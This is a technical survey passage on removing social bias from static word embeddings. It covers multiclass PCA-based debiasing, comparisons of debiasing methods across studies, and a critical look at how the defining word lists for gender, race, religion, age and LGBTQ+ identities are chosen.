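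To see how three groups behave, take a single defining set with invented three-dimensional vectors. The set's mean is (2, 2, 5).

| Word | Vector | Difference from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| mosque | (4, 2, 5) | (2, 0, 0) |
| church | (1, 3, 5) | (−1, 1, 0) |
| synagogue | (1, 1, 5) | (−1, −1, 0) |

The third coordinate, which could stand for being a place of worship, is the same for all three words, so centering removes it. The squared entries sum to 6 in the first coordinate and 2 in the second. PCA therefore returns (1, 0, 0), which explains 75% of the variance, and then (0, 1, 0), which explains the remaining 25%.

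The differences between three word vectors and their mean add up to zero, so any two of them determine the third. The differences therefore span at most two dimensions, and in general m groups need up to m − 1. One dimension is enough for three words only if their vectors lie on a straight line.

Keeping only one component leaves part of the bias in place. Suppose "greedy" has the vector (1, −2, 2). Its dot products with the three religious words are:

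| "greedy" after removing | church | synagogue | mosque |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| the first component | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| both components | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Removing the first component narrows the gap between the associations of "greedy" with "mosque" and "church", but leaves the gap between "church" and "synagogue" at 4. "Synagogue" also replaces "mosque" as the word most strongly associated with "greedy". Removing both components makes all three associations equal.

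The equalising step of hard debiasing would close the remaining gap even with one component, but it would also give some words identical vectors. That step gives the words of a set the same vector except for their positions within the bias subspace, and sets those positions so that every vector has unit length. A one-dimensional subspace has only two such positions, one on each side. "Church" and "synagogue" are on the same side, so their vectors would become identical. The same would happen to at least two words in any set of three. Manzini and colleagues mention that their method involves a "loss of resolution", but this seems to understate the problem when k is 1.

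With three groups, a component also lacks ends that each stand for one group, as the male and female ends do for gender. In the example, the first component has "mosque" at one end and both "church" and "synagogue" at the other, so a negative score could mean that a word is associated with Christianity, Judaism or both. If the three words were equally far apart, the two components would each explain 50% of the variance, and any pair of perpendicular directions in the plane would fit equally well. The plane would still be meaningful, but the individual components would be arbitrary, and a small change to the word list could greatly change their directions.

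Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure the size of a word's bias component but not the extremes of each group. When they needed a score for one religion, they gave each group word c its own direction instead:

b = (c − μ) / |c − μ|

For "synagogue" in the example, this is (−0.71, −0.71, 0), which points away from both of the other words.

### How many components to keep

Manzini and colleagues suggest choosing k by inspecting how much variance each component explains, or by setting a threshold. They do not report which k produced their main results. Their code, *Debiasing Multiclass Word Embeddings* on GitHub, sets k to 1 by default, although the example command for religion sets it to 2. The default is a poor choice for race and religion because one component cannot normally represent three groups.

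For m groups, m − 1 dimensions is a natural starting point, but real word lists span more. The race list in WEFE's software guide *Bias Mitigation (Debias)* has six sets, including ("black", "caucasian", "asian") and ("africa", "europe", "asia"). Together the sets contain ten different words, and their differences can span up to eight dimensions. "America" and "europe" both stand for the white group in this list, so a component that separates them reflects a difference between continents, not races. Later components tend to capture more of this kind of variation, and projecting them out removes meaning without much benefit.

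Explained variance needs a baseline. Ten pairs span at most ten dimensions, so the first component must explain at least 10% of the variance, even for random vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues averaged over 1,000 draws of ten random vectors in 300 dimensions and found that explained variance declined gradually from one component to the next. For their ten gender pairs, one component explained most of the variance, far more than any other. Kresin and colleagues found about 48% with their own list. For three groups, a first component that explains 50% may only mean that the groups are equally far apart.

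A low figure means no single direction fits the defining sets. The groups may need more dimensions, the words may differ in topic or second meanings as well as in group, or the differences may be mostly noise. Noise is a particular risk when people use the words for different groups in similar ways. Van der Togt and colleagues found that in text from Wikipedia and the New York Times, explained variance tended to be lower when the two word lists were more similar in meaning. In book reviews, the relationship was almost absent or slightly reversed.

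A high figure does not guarantee a good direction. The badly centred example reached 100% because any single pair does, and van der Togt and colleagues found a few lists for which shuffled pairs scored higher than correct ones. It is safer to also rank the vocabulary along the component and check whether the words at the ends belong to the intended groups.

### The Reddit experiment

Manzini and colleagues tested their method on word2vec vectors trained on about 56 million sentences by Reddit users in the United States. The sentences came from an existing collection of posts that groups users by country, based on the forums they use and the labels they give themselves. The researchers chose American users because most research on stereotypes covers the United States, and they warn that the word lists may not suit other countries.

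The gender lists came from Bolukbasi et al. and Caliskan et al. For race and religion, Manzini et al. collected stereotypes mainly from social science, including studies of ethnic slurs, perceptions of minority managers, and Muslims in American popular culture. The racial groups were Caucasians, African Americans and Asian Americans, and the religious groups were Christians, Jews and Muslims. To show that the vectors contained such stereotypes, Manzini et al. trained five embeddings on the same text and kept only the analogies that appeared in all five. These included "black is to homeless as caucasian is to servicemen" and "jew is to greedy as muslim is to powerless".

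They then applied hard debiasing and soft debiasing, a gentler method that shrinks the bias component while trying to preserve similarities between words. These are the MAC scores:

| Category | Original | Hard debiasing | Soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.700 | 0.747 |
| Race | 0.892 | 0.925 | 0.985 |
| Religion | 0.859 | 0.934 | 0.894 |

All six changes were statistically significant, with the highest p-value (0.03) for hard debiasing on race. MAC was closer to 1 after soft debiasing for gender and race, and after hard debiasing for religion. The religion scores mean that the average cosine between religious words and stereotypes fell from 0.141 to 0.066 with hard debiasing and to 0.106 with soft debiasing. MAC does not measure whether the three religions became more equal.

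To check whether the vectors were still useful, Manzini and colleagues ran three standard language tasks on sentences containing at least one affected word. The tasks were labelling parts of speech, finding names and dividing sentences into phrases. They either swapped the new vectors into a finished model or retrained the model with them. The F-score for parts of speech, which started at about 0.96, changed as follows:

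| Method | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, vectors swapped | −0.010 | −0.012 | −0.035 |
| Hard, model retrained | −0.014 | −0.017 | −0.034 |
| Soft, vectors swapped | −0.010 | −0.011 | −0.024 |
| Soft, model retrained | +0.002 | −0.001 | −0.010 |

Manzini and colleagues consider these changes minor and conclude that the vectors kept their usefulness. That is fair for gender and race, but hard debiasing for religion reduced performance two to three times as much. They also report that performance improved on the other two tasks, but these figures cannot all be right. For finding names after hard debiasing for religion, they report a gain of 0.0103 on a starting score of 0.9971, which would give an F-score of 1.0074, above the maximum of 1. The phrase scores for religion have the same problem.

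Their last test adapted Gonen and Goldberg's neighbour count to religion. For each religion, they found the 500 words furthest along its direction b and counted how many were among each profession's 100 nearest neighbours. The table shows the correlation between this count and the profession's original bias.

| Group word | Original | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jew | 0.767 | 0.795 | 0.718 | 0.736 |
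| christian | 0.925 | 0.835 | 0.825 | 0.832 |
| muslim | 0.858 | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.712 |

Manzini and colleagues concluded that removing the bias subspace does not break up the clusters of similarly biased words, and the remaining correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 support this conclusion. The table is also consistent with three religions needing two dimensions. Removing one component lowered the correlation for "christian" and "muslim" but slightly raised it for "jew". Removing a second brought all three below their original values, and removing a third made almost no difference. These changes are small and come from one embedding, so they are only suggestive.

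### Comparing methods on religion

In *'Thy algorithm shalt not bear false witness'*, Schlender and Spanakis (2020) compared three debiasing methods on religion, using published word2vec, GloVe and ConceptNet vectors. They first scored analogies by the cosine between the two word differences. "Christian is to judgemental as Muslim is to terrorist" scored 0.247 in word2vec, not far below "Muslim is to Islam as Christian is to Christianity" at 0.271. The analogy in the title of Manzini and colleagues' paper, "Black is to criminal as Caucasian is to police", scored only 0.073, which suggests that a stereotype that is strong in one embedding can be weak in another.

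For hard debiasing, they extended Manzini and colleagues' religion list by hand to 11 sets. They compared it with SoftWEAT, a method from Popović and colleagues that moves only the words for each religion and their neighbours, and with conceptor debiasing, which dampens a whole range of bias directions instead of deleting a few. In this table, a score of 0 is best on both measures:

| Method | WEAT: word2vec | WEAT: GloVe | WEAT: ConceptNet | 1 − MAC: word2vec | 1 − MAC: GloVe | 1 − MAC: ConceptNet |
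|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.676 | 0.767 | 0.118 | 0.168 | 0.005 |
| Hard | 0.001 | 0.038 | 0.004 | 0.110 | 0.156 | 0.006 |
| Conceptor | 0.171 | 0.063 | 0.303 | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| SoftWEAT | 0.316 | 0.410 | 0.836 | 0.078 | 0.119 | 0.014 |

Hard debiasing almost eliminated the WEAT differences but barely changed MAC. Schlender and Spanakis suggest that it may have introduced new bias, because in word2vec it improved the MAC distances for Judaism and slightly worsened those for Christianity and Islam. A simpler explanation is that hard debiasing places neutral words at equal distances from the words in each set, so differences between religions disappear almost by construction wherever WEAT uses those words. Moving three groups to a common distance usually brings some closer to the stereotypes and takes others further away, and the average need not change.

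On this reading, the near-zero WEAT scores are less impressive than they look, and the poor MAC scores are less worrying. The earlier MAC gains may not generalise well. Hard debiasing for religion cut the average similarity to stereotypes by about half in the Reddit vectors, but by only 6 to 7% in these word2vec and GloVe vectors.

The third measure, relative negative sentiment bias, is closer to a real application. A classifier trained on positive and negative words estimates how negative each religion's words are, and the score measures how far these estimates are from equal. Hard debiasing did best, followed by conceptor debiasing and then SoftWEAT.

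Schlender and Spanakis nevertheless recommend conceptor debiasing, because it did well on every measure and reduced measured bias by an average of 82% in word2vec, 97% in GloVe and 55% in ConceptNet. This makes sense if the aim is to move all religions away from the stereotypes, but hard debiasing came first on both measures that compare groups, so their results support using it to treat religions alike. In word2vec, conceptor debiasing even reversed the original ranking. The classifier rated words for Islam the most likely of the three religions to be negative before debiasing and the least likely afterwards.

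## Choosing word lists for gender, race, religion and age

A projection removes any consistent difference between the words in the defining sets, even one unrelated to the group. If the words for one group also refer to richer people, the bias direction includes wealth, and debiasing makes the vectors for "banker" and "beggar" more similar. The choice of words therefore matters as much as the algebra. *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space* (2024) describes the usual way of choosing word pairs as ad hoc, even though their number, order and combination strongly affect the resulting direction.

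### What a good defining set needs

The words in a set should differ only in the group they name. "Bachelor" and "spinster" both mean an unmarried person, but "spinster" is also disparaging. They are one of 75 gender pairs that Dev and Phillips used to swap words in training text. Each word should be frequent, because a rare word's vector is learned from few examples and is noisier. The words should also have few other senses, and the differences between their vectors should be roughly parallel from one set to the next.

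Even gender pairs that look good can give different results. In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) used each of the ten gender pairs from Bolukbasi and colleagues separately to label 320 professions male or female. All ten pairs gave the same label for only about a quarter of the professions, whether the measure was direct bias or RIPA. With RIPA, "surgeon" was labelled male using "she" and "he" but female using "woman" and "man".

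Many professions score close to zero, where a tiny shift reverses the label, so the reversals alone could overstate the problem. But changing the pair also moved the score by more than one standard deviation about two thirds of the time. Agreement between "gal, guy" and "Gal, Guy" on direct bias was 0.03, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, probably because the capitalised words are also first names. These results are a strong argument against relying on one pair, but a weaker one against combining ten, because some of the peculiarities of single pairs then cancel out.

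Two proposals would make the choice of word lists more formal. *Bias Silhouette Analysis* tests how accurate and robust the lists are by running a bias measure with different subsets of them on two reference embeddings, one biased and one unbiased. *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces* (Taylor, Stoltz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reliability coefficient that works for any kind of list.

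### Gender

Gender is the easiest category to choose English words for, because pronouns and kinship terms come in natural pairs, but the two kinds are not interchangeable. Zhang and colleagues compared the pairs with a 1974 psychological inventory of traits that people considered desirable in men or in women, such as "assertive" and "compassionate". "Mother" and "father" matched the inventory best. The researchers suggest that writers may seldom mention these traits near "he" and "she". A list that mixes pronouns with kinship terms is therefore safer than either kind alone.

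Longer lists are not necessarily better. The gender list of Dwyer and colleagues at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority has 42 pairs, including "governess" and "governor". A governess teaches children in a private home and a governor runs a state or a prison, so the pair adds occupation and power to the direction. The list also has "uncle" and "aunt" in the opposite order from the other pairs. This is harmless in PCA on half-vectors, but it would affect a direction computed by simply averaging the differences.

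Dev and Phillips noticed that many of the most gendered words in their vectors were first names, and tried names in place of pronouns. They took ten common names for each sex and avoided ambiguous ones such as "hope". Names do not come in opposites, so they dropped the pairing and subtracted the average male vector m from the average female vector s:

v = (s − m) / |s − m|

The angle between this direction and the one from ordinary gender pairs was about 36 degrees (cosine 0.809). The next table compares linear projection along each direction. Higher is better on every measure except WEAT, where 0 is best.

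| Measure | Original | Gender pairs removed | Names removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECT, using gender pairs | 0.798 | 0.996 | 0.943 |
| ECT, using names | 0.832 | 0.935 | 0.999 |
| EQT | 0.128 | 0.283 | 0.291 |
| WEAT | 1.623 | 1.233 | 1.219 |
| SimLex | 0.324 | 0.321 | 0.321 |
| Google analogies | 0.623 | 0.565 | 0.584 |

Dev and Phillips conclude that names often give a more effective gender subspace, but the table supports only the claim that they work about as well. Each direction scores better on the version of ECT that uses its own words, and the other gaps are small. The names are also more ambiguous than intended. "Carolina" is part of the names of two US states, "victoria" is a state in Australia, and "jackson" and "scott" are common surnames.

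### Race, and what else names reveal

Unlike gender, race has no pronouns to use in a word list. Labels such as "black" and "white" are also colours and surnames, "caucasian" is rare outside official and medical writing, and "African American" is two words, which most static embeddings treat separately. First names avoid these problems, and Caliskan and colleagues had already used them to measure racial bias. Dev and Phillips used them to remove it, with twelve names per group, including "brad" and "emily" for European Americans, "jamal" and "latonya" for African Americans, and "alejandro" and "sofia" for Hispanic people. Each list has eight men's names and four women's, so gender should largely cancel out when the groups are compared.

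The words closest to the Hispanic end of the resulting direction included "latino" and "hispanic", which suggests that the names had found the right group. They also included "drugs" and "illegal". Near the African-American end were several slang terms for Black people. The WEAT scores with positive and negative words, measured on separate names, fell as follows:

| Groups compared | Before | After |
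|---|---|---|
| European-American and African-American names | 1.803 | 0.425 |
| European-American and Hispanic names | 1.461 | 0.480 |
| Names of young and old people | 0.915 | 0.704 |

Dev and Phillips also list nationality among the things that names reveal, but they report no separate experiment on it. In her dissertation, *The Geometry of Distributed Representations*, Dev (2020) derived a nationality direction from demonyms (words for people from particular countries) rather than names.

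First names also tend to vary with parents' class, so a direction from "brad" to "jamal" may include income and education. Removing that direction would then weaken associations with poverty as well as race, and a fall in WEAT cannot show which of the two the projection removed. Religion is another confound because "hakim", "kareem", "jamal" and "rasheed" are Arabic names common among Muslims around the world.

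Names also go in and out of fashion. Antoniak and Mimno cite work by Sedoc and Ungar in which different classes of words, such as names and pronouns, gave different subspaces, some of which represented age instead of the intended gender. Matching names across groups by decade of birth would reduce this problem.

Differences in word frequency are harder to fix. Dev and Phillips found that many Hispanic names were too rare in Wikipedia to have good vectors, so they chose names that were common both among people and in the text. These names have better vectors, but the selection favours names shared by many famous people. The vectors for "Augusto" and "Octavio", for example, may reflect dictators and poets more than ordinary Hispanic Americans.

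Lists of surnames can fail to separate racial groups. Antoniak and Mimno tested published word lists with a measure they call coherence. They ranked the whole vocabulary along the bias direction, took the difference between the two lists' average ranks, and scaled it from 0 to 1. Lists of male and female relatives scored 0.909, but lists of "Black" and "white" surnames scored only 0.050. Both surname lists include "harris" and "robinson", because US census data do not separate the two groups well by surname.

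Group labels did much better, with a coherence of 0.910 for Asian and Caucasian terms. High coherence shows that a direction separates the two lists, but these lists include "china" and "america", so the direction may partly reflect differences between countries rather than races.

### Religion

For religion, researchers can use the names of believers ("christian", "jew", "muslim"), buildings ("church", "synagogue", "mosque") or texts ("bible", "torah", "quran"). Each kind has its own problems. "Christian" is also a man's name, so its embedding mixes the two uses. "Jew" can sound hostile where "Jewish" would not, so it may appear in more negative contexts for that reason alone. "Church" can mean a building or an institution, and "bible" can mean an authoritative handbook, as in "a cook's bible", a sense that "torah" rarely has.

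A list that combines words for believers, buildings and texts is likely to give a purer subspace than a list of any one kind, because the difference between the religions should recur in all three kinds, while these impurities vary from kind to kind. Dev's dissertation used only words for believers. These words are the most closely related to the people debiasing is meant to protect, but a direction from them alone may miss bias against "mosque".

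The order of the words also matters. Antoniak and Mimno found that shuffling some published pairs of Christian and Muslim words changed how much variance the leading component explained in vectors trained on New York Times articles. Many religious words, unlike "church" and "mosque", have no exact counterpart in another faith. For these, subtracting the average of one list from the average of the other, as Dev and Phillips did with names, avoids having to pair the words.

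### Age

Adjectives seem the natural choice for age, but "old" and "young" describe much besides people, including buildings, wine and companies. Life stages such as "adult" and "child" refer to people more reliably, though they contrast adults with children and say little about the old. The age list of Dwyer and colleagues mixes both kinds in nine pairs:

- "old" and "young", "older" and "younger", "elderly" and "youthful"
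- "age" and "youth", "elder" and "youngster", "adult" and "child"
- "mature" and "immature", "senior" and "junior", "boomer" and "millennial"

"Mature" and "immature" often describe character, and "senior" and "junior" often describe rank. In GloVe, the words furthest toward youth along the age direction included "athleticism", "exuberant" and "scrappy", and those furthest toward old age included "died", "married" and "surviving". These look like the vocabulary of sports reports and obituaries. The direction seems to reflect both age and the kinds of article in which journalists mention it.

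For age, Dev and Phillips again used names, comparing those from the early 1900s, such as "horace" and "ruth", with those from the late 1900s and early 2000s, such as "taylor" and "ethan". Their plot showed a clear link between these names and age-related words, but projection reduced the WEAT score much less than it did for race. The choice of names may explain this. The older list includes "william", "john" and "elizabeth", which have never gone out of use, and the newer list includes "arthur", which was common in the United States around 1900. Many people in Wikipedia with the older names are also historical figures, so the direction may partly separate history from the present.

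### The Financial Conduct Authority's lists

Dwyer and colleagues published lists in January 2025 for gender, age, ethnicity, disability, region and socioeconomic background, but not religion. They used them to test hard debiasing and stress that the lists were not meant to be complete or definitive. That is a fair defence of a pilot study. The lists are still worth examining, because they show how easily a defining set can capture something other than the intended category. These are the ten ethnicity pairs:

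| Pair | What else it separates |
|---|---|
| migrant, citizen | legal status, and moving for work |
| minority, majority | size, as in votes and shareholdings |
| immigrant, native | place of birth, and native plants or speakers |
| foreign, english | nationality and language, and foreign policy or currency |
| eastern, western | compass direction, and Cold War blocs |
| asia, europe | continents, with their markets and sports competitions |
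| asian, european | continents again, and the institutions of the European Union |
| developing, developed | national income, and unfinished versus finished work |
| south, north | compass direction |
| brown, white | colour, and two common surnames |

Peculiarities shared by several pairs affect the leading component more than those of a single pair. Here three pairs concern migration or nationality, and at least four concern geography. In GloVe, the words furthest toward one end of the ethnicity direction were "laborers", "migrants", "unskilled", "remittances", "inflows" and "farmworkers". In word2vec they included "boatpeople" and "immigration". The lists thus produced a direction closer to labour migration than to ethnicity. Projecting it out would weaken the meaning of "remittances", a word that a bank needs, and could leave much of the prejudice against citizens of minority ethnicity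 in place.

The ethnicity list also omits "black", although the researchers' analogy test compares "white" with "black". It includes the pair "south" and "north", which appears in reverse order in the region list. Because the researchers removed ethnicity before region, the ethnicity step had already removed some of the north–south difference.

The region list is meant to capture differences within the UK, but Dwyer and colleagues acknowledge that "north" and "south" have other associations in text from around the world. The list also pairs "industry" with "services" and "industrial" with "market", which builds an economic stereotype of the north into the definition. The region direction in GloVe had "textile", "machinery" and "smokestacks" at one end. The disability list similarly includes "weakness" and "strength", and the socioeconomic list includes "employment" and "benefits", so these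 lists also define groups by stereotypes or real economic distinctions.

One possible sign of the problem is that none of the directions in the static embeddings, not even the one for gender, explained more than 40% of the variance in its pairs. Dwyer and colleagues also reuse their defining words as WEAT target words, so "mature" and "immature" appear in both the age and responsibility lists. This overlap partly builds an association between age and responsibility into the test.

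### Where word lists come from

Poor lists are common because researchers often reuse earlier ones. Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 lists of "seed" words, which define a group or concept, from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven papers extracted words from a body of text, seven reused lists from earlier work, six borrowed from the social sciences, and five selected words by hand. A few used existing lexicons, crowd workers or population records, and many papers combined several of these methods.

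Each source has a weakness. Lists from psychology have usually had some validation, but on people rather than word vectors. Words extracted from the text are frequent enough, but some may have unintended associations. Crowd workers can write their own prejudices into a list, as in one for ugliness that contains "fat" and "wrinkled". Any test with that list would find older people uglier almost by definition, because "wrinkled" already describes old age. Similarly, a list for domestic work contains "mom" and "mum", which makes an association with women circular.

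To test how much the choice of word list matters, Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar asking whether book reviewers portray women more negatively in some genres than in others. They measured how close six published lists of female words were to a set of unpleasant words, in vectors trained on Goodreads reviews. The lists gave similar results for romance novels but widely varying results for history and biography, so the scholar's answer would depend on the list. Van der Togt and colleagues found the same inconsistency in their replication.

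One of the six lists consists of words such as "baker", "counselor", "nanny" and "socialite", which are female by stereotype at most, so some of the variation comes from lists that do not define women. That is a reason to inspect lists before reusing them, but it does not show that every reasonable list gives a different answer. Inspection is not enough, however, because Zhang and colleagues' ten gender pairs give conflicting results.

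Antoniak and Mimno recommend tracing where a list came from, publishing it in full with the reasons for each choice, and repeating the analysis with alternative lists. The last step is the most useful, because it shows whether a conclusion depends on the choice of words. Publishing the full list also matters, because papers do not always do so. Antoniak and Mimno found some lists only in program code and contradictory versions of others, and they could not find one paper's full list.

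### Other countries and languages

Lists of names and occupations often come from the US census, the Bureau of Labor Statistics or the Social Security Administration. Antoniak and Mimno point out that the text used to train the embeddings may come from elsewhere, since many Wikipedia authors are not American. Comparing "brad" with "jamal" would be of little use for studying race in Britain or Brazil, where the groups and their names differ.

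Ordinary word pairs can also produce a direction that reflects local events in the training text. Antoniak and Mimno trained vectors on New York Times articles from April to June 2016 and computed a gender direction from the standard pairs. The words furthest toward the male end included "pitching", "baseball" and "syndergaard", the surname of a New York Mets pitcher. Projecting out gender in such a small collection of text would also remove some information about baseball.

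Researchers need new word lists and new checks for Finnish, Turkish and Spanish, rather than translations of the English lists. Finnish and Turkish each use one pronoun for both "he" and "she", so the most reliable English pair has no equivalent. Spanish has separate pronouns, but it also marks gender in many nouns and adjectives, so a direction from "él" to "ella" may capture grammar as well as social gender.

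### Names without group labels

One way around choosing groups is to let the differences between names define the subspace. Cafferata and Beiró (2025), in *Agnostic debiasing of static embeddings*, proposed this at an Argentine conference. They took 12,447 entries from a database of US baby names, in capitalised and sometimes also lower-case form, and sampled a million differences between the names' GloVe vectors. They then ran PCA on the differences, kept the leading components that together explain 35% of the variance, and removed them from every word:

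X′ = X − X WᵀW

Here the rows of X are the word vectors and the rows of W are the components. Nobody labels a name as male, Black or old. The assumption is that if names differ mainly by gender, ethnicity, religion and generation, the leading components will capture these differences.

Differences between randomly paired names vary along the same directions as the names themselves, with twice the variance. The method therefore removes the main ways in which American first names differ. These may include social categories, but also frequency, capitalisation and whether a name is also a surname or a place. Users of the method don't have to choose groups, but they also can't control what it removes.

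To test it without names, Cafferata and Beiró wrote new WEAT lists for six comparisons and added two existing gender tests. They compared their method with hard debiasing for gender and with GN-GloVe, a version of GloVe trained to store gender in a few coordinates that users can delete. Scores near 0 are best:

| Comparison | GloVe | Hard debiasing for gender | GN-GloVe | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
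| Gender: maths and arts | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Gender: science and arts | 0.35 | −0.01 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Western and Asian | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Latin American and Anglo-American | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Heteronormative and queer | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Young and old | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 | −0.08 |
| Christian and Muslim | 1.21 | 1.26 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Caucasian and Black | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.46 |

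The names method reduced every score, and greatly reduced those for religion, age and Latin American terms. It hardly changed the Western–Asian comparison, perhaps because many Asian Americans have common English first names. GN-GloVe did better on three comparisons, but Cafferata and Beiró suspect this was only because it lost meaning. GN-GloVe's score on a control test, whether flowers are more pleasant than insects, fell from 2.24 to 1.18, compared with 2.14 for the names method. Two of these scores exceed WEAT's usual maximum of 2, so they are best compared only with each other.

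Much gender information remained, and a classifier could still recover words' former gender labels with 97.3% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. The journal version, *Name-Based Embedding Debiasing* (Cafferata and Beiró, 2026), adds an analysis of 1,906 personality adjectives. In the original vectors, words such as "charming" and "great" leaned toward white and Christian terms, and words such as "mannerless" toward Black and Muslim ones. Debiasing reduced these leanings and mixed the groups of adjectives for race and religion, but the adjectives closest to each gender still followed stereotypes.

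More surprisingly, the vectors improved on all five word-similarity benchmarks, with SimLex rising from 0.44 to 0.49. Removing bias alone is unlikely to make vectors better at judging whether two ordinary verbs are similar, so the gain suggests that the method also removed something unrelated to social groups, such as an effect of word frequency. Removing the same number of leading components computed from ordinary nouns would show how much the result depends on names, but Cafferata and Beiró did not make that comparison.

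## Word lists for sexual orientation and gender identity

First names gave workable directions for race and age, but they carry almost no information about sexual orientation. Word lists for LGBTQ+ people (lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender, queer and others) therefore have to rely on labels. The obvious pairs are "gay" and "straight", and "transgender" and "cisgender" (having a gender that matches the one assigned at birth), but both work much less well for defining a direction than "he" and "she".

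### Problems with the labels

"Straight" more often describes a line, a road or a run of wins than a person, so the difference between its vector and that of "gay" partly reflects geometry and sport. Short forms are even more ambiguous. *PRIDE* (Menke and Hagendorff, 2025) tested language models on pairs of sentences that differ only in the identity term. A score of 50 is neutral, and higher scores mean more bias against queer people. In Google's Gemma 7B, "pansexual" scored 94 but "pan" only 20, and "demisexual" scored almost 100 but "demi" only 27. Each short form refers to the same people as the long one, so the gap probably comes from the short form's other meanings. Unlike a static embedding, a language model can use the rest of the sentence to tell these meanings apart.

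The majority terms are also a problem because writers seldom mention that someone is straight or cisgender. Readers assume it, and linguists call such a default "unmarked". In *Queer NLP*, a survey of research on language technology and queer people, Weber, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that unnatural phrases such as "straight man" may make test results unreliable. Pronouns avoid this problem because English writers use "he" or "she" for almost everyone.

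The word frequencies in *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues, 2021) show how large the imbalance is. "He" is 2.7 times as common as "she", but "transgender" is about 40 times as common as "cisgender". The few texts that do use "cisgender" are mostly about gender identity, so its vector reflects that discussion and not the lives of cisgender people in general. In GloVe vectors that Dev and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, it was among the nearest neighbours of "agender" and "nonbinary". These are its cosines with four occupations, alongside those of other gender words:

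| | man | woman | transgender | cisgender | nonbinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| engineer | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.04 | −0.23 | −0.24 |
| nurse | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| stylist | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

In the table, all four jobs are closer to "transgender" than to "cisgender", although nearly all doctors are cisgender. This is more likely due to a difference in how often the two words appear than to a stereotype. A direction from "cisgender" to "transgender" would include this frequency difference, and projecting out that direction would remove some frequency information from every other word.

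Some words, such as "queer", are also used both as insults and as proud self-descriptions, and a static embedding blends the two uses in whatever proportion they occur in the training text. "Homosexual" and "heterosexual" are the best-matched pair, since they have the same form and register and few other senses. But "homosexual" has a long association with medicine and crime, and gay and lesbian people tend to dislike it as a label. A direction computed from this pair would partly separate clinical writing about a supposed disorder from other clinical writing.

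### Separate attributes, separate sets

Sexual orientation concerns whom someone is attracted to, and gender identity concerns the person's own gender, so a transgender woman can be straight, lesbian or bisexual. A set such as ("straight", "gay", "bisexual", "transgender") follows the LGBTQ+ acronym but mixes the two, making being transgender an alternative to being straight.

Dev and colleagues also distinguish two aspects of gender identity in Western societies: how someone's gender relates to male and female, and whether it matches the gender assigned at birth. This suggests at least three kinds of defining set. The sets below are illustrations and would need testing.

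| Attribute | Defining set | Intended contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | "heterosexual", "homosexual", "bisexual", "asexual" | whom people are attracted to, if anyone |
| Gender | "male", "female", "nonbinary" | which gender people have |
| Transgender status | "transgender", "cisgender" | whether gender matches the one assigned at birth |

Since m groups need up to m − 1 dimensions, the orientation set spans up to three and the gender set up to two. Both sets also capture other distinctions. "Asexual" and "bisexual" are also botanical terms, so one component of the orientation subspace might separate plants from people. Replacing "homosexual" with "gay" and "lesbian" avoids the clinical tone but brings in gender, because "lesbian" refers only to women. Projecting out the difference between those two words would also remove part of the male–female difference.

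Menke and Hagendorff also separated orientation from gender identity, and their term lists are a useful starting point. But they put "queer" under orientation, although many people use it to describe their gender, and "intersex" under gender identity, although it describes physical characteristics.

A defining set also assumes that each person belongs to one group. Dev and colleagues surveyed 19 non-binary people, meaning people whose gender is not simply male or female. Fourteen ticked "non-binary", six "genderqueer", six "agender", three "woman" and two "man", so some must have ticked more than one. Some objected to treating "non-binary" as a single third gender, as the gender set in the table does. The sample was small and almost entirely white, and everyone in it was familiar with AI, but the objection doesn't depend on how many people share it. If the groups overlap, the vectors of a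 few labels cannot represent them as separate points.

### Non-binary people and the male–female direction

Most work on gender bias uses only male and female words. As Ethayarajh and colleagues point out, projection can make a word unbiased only with respect to the pairs that define the subspace. An example with invented vectors shows what this means for "xe", one of several neopronouns (new pronouns that some non-binary people use). Let "he" be (−1, 1), "she" (1, 1), "xe" (0, −1) and "doctor" (−0.5, 2). The direction from "he" to "she" is (1, 0), and these are the dot products with "doctor":

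| | he | she | xe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before projection | 2.5 | 1.5 | −2 |
| After projection | 2 | 2 | −2 |

"Doctor" is now equally close to "he" and "she", and its direct bias is zero. But it is still far from "xe", and the gap between "she" and "xe" has grown from 3.5 to 4. Measures based on the male–female direction would not detect this. They would also score "xe" as neutral, like "table", because its component along that direction is zero.

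In real embeddings, "xe" barely has a meaning to protect. Dev and colleagues counted pronouns in 4.5 billion tokens of English Wikipedia from March 2021:

| Word | Occurrences | Nearest neighbours in GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| he | 15 million | his, man, himself |
| she | 4.8 million | her, woman, herself |
| they | 4.9 million | their, them, but |
| xe | 4,500 | xa, gtx, xf |
| ze | 7,400 | ya, gan, zo |

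Neopronouns are even rarer than these low counts suggest, because "xe" was mostly the name of an organisation and "ze" was mostly a Polish word. "They" is frequent but mostly plural, so its vector contains little information about people who use it as a singular pronoun. Projection cannot fix this, because it only removes information from vectors, and these vectors lack the relevant information.

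Dev and colleagues also found negative associations. Using pleasant and unpleasant words, they report WEAT scores of 0.2 for binary versus non-binary pronouns, 0.718 for other gender words such as "woman" and "genderqueer", and 0.916 for both sets combined. The last score is almost exactly the sum of the other two, which suggests that these are raw test statistics and so can't be compared with the effect sizes in other studies.

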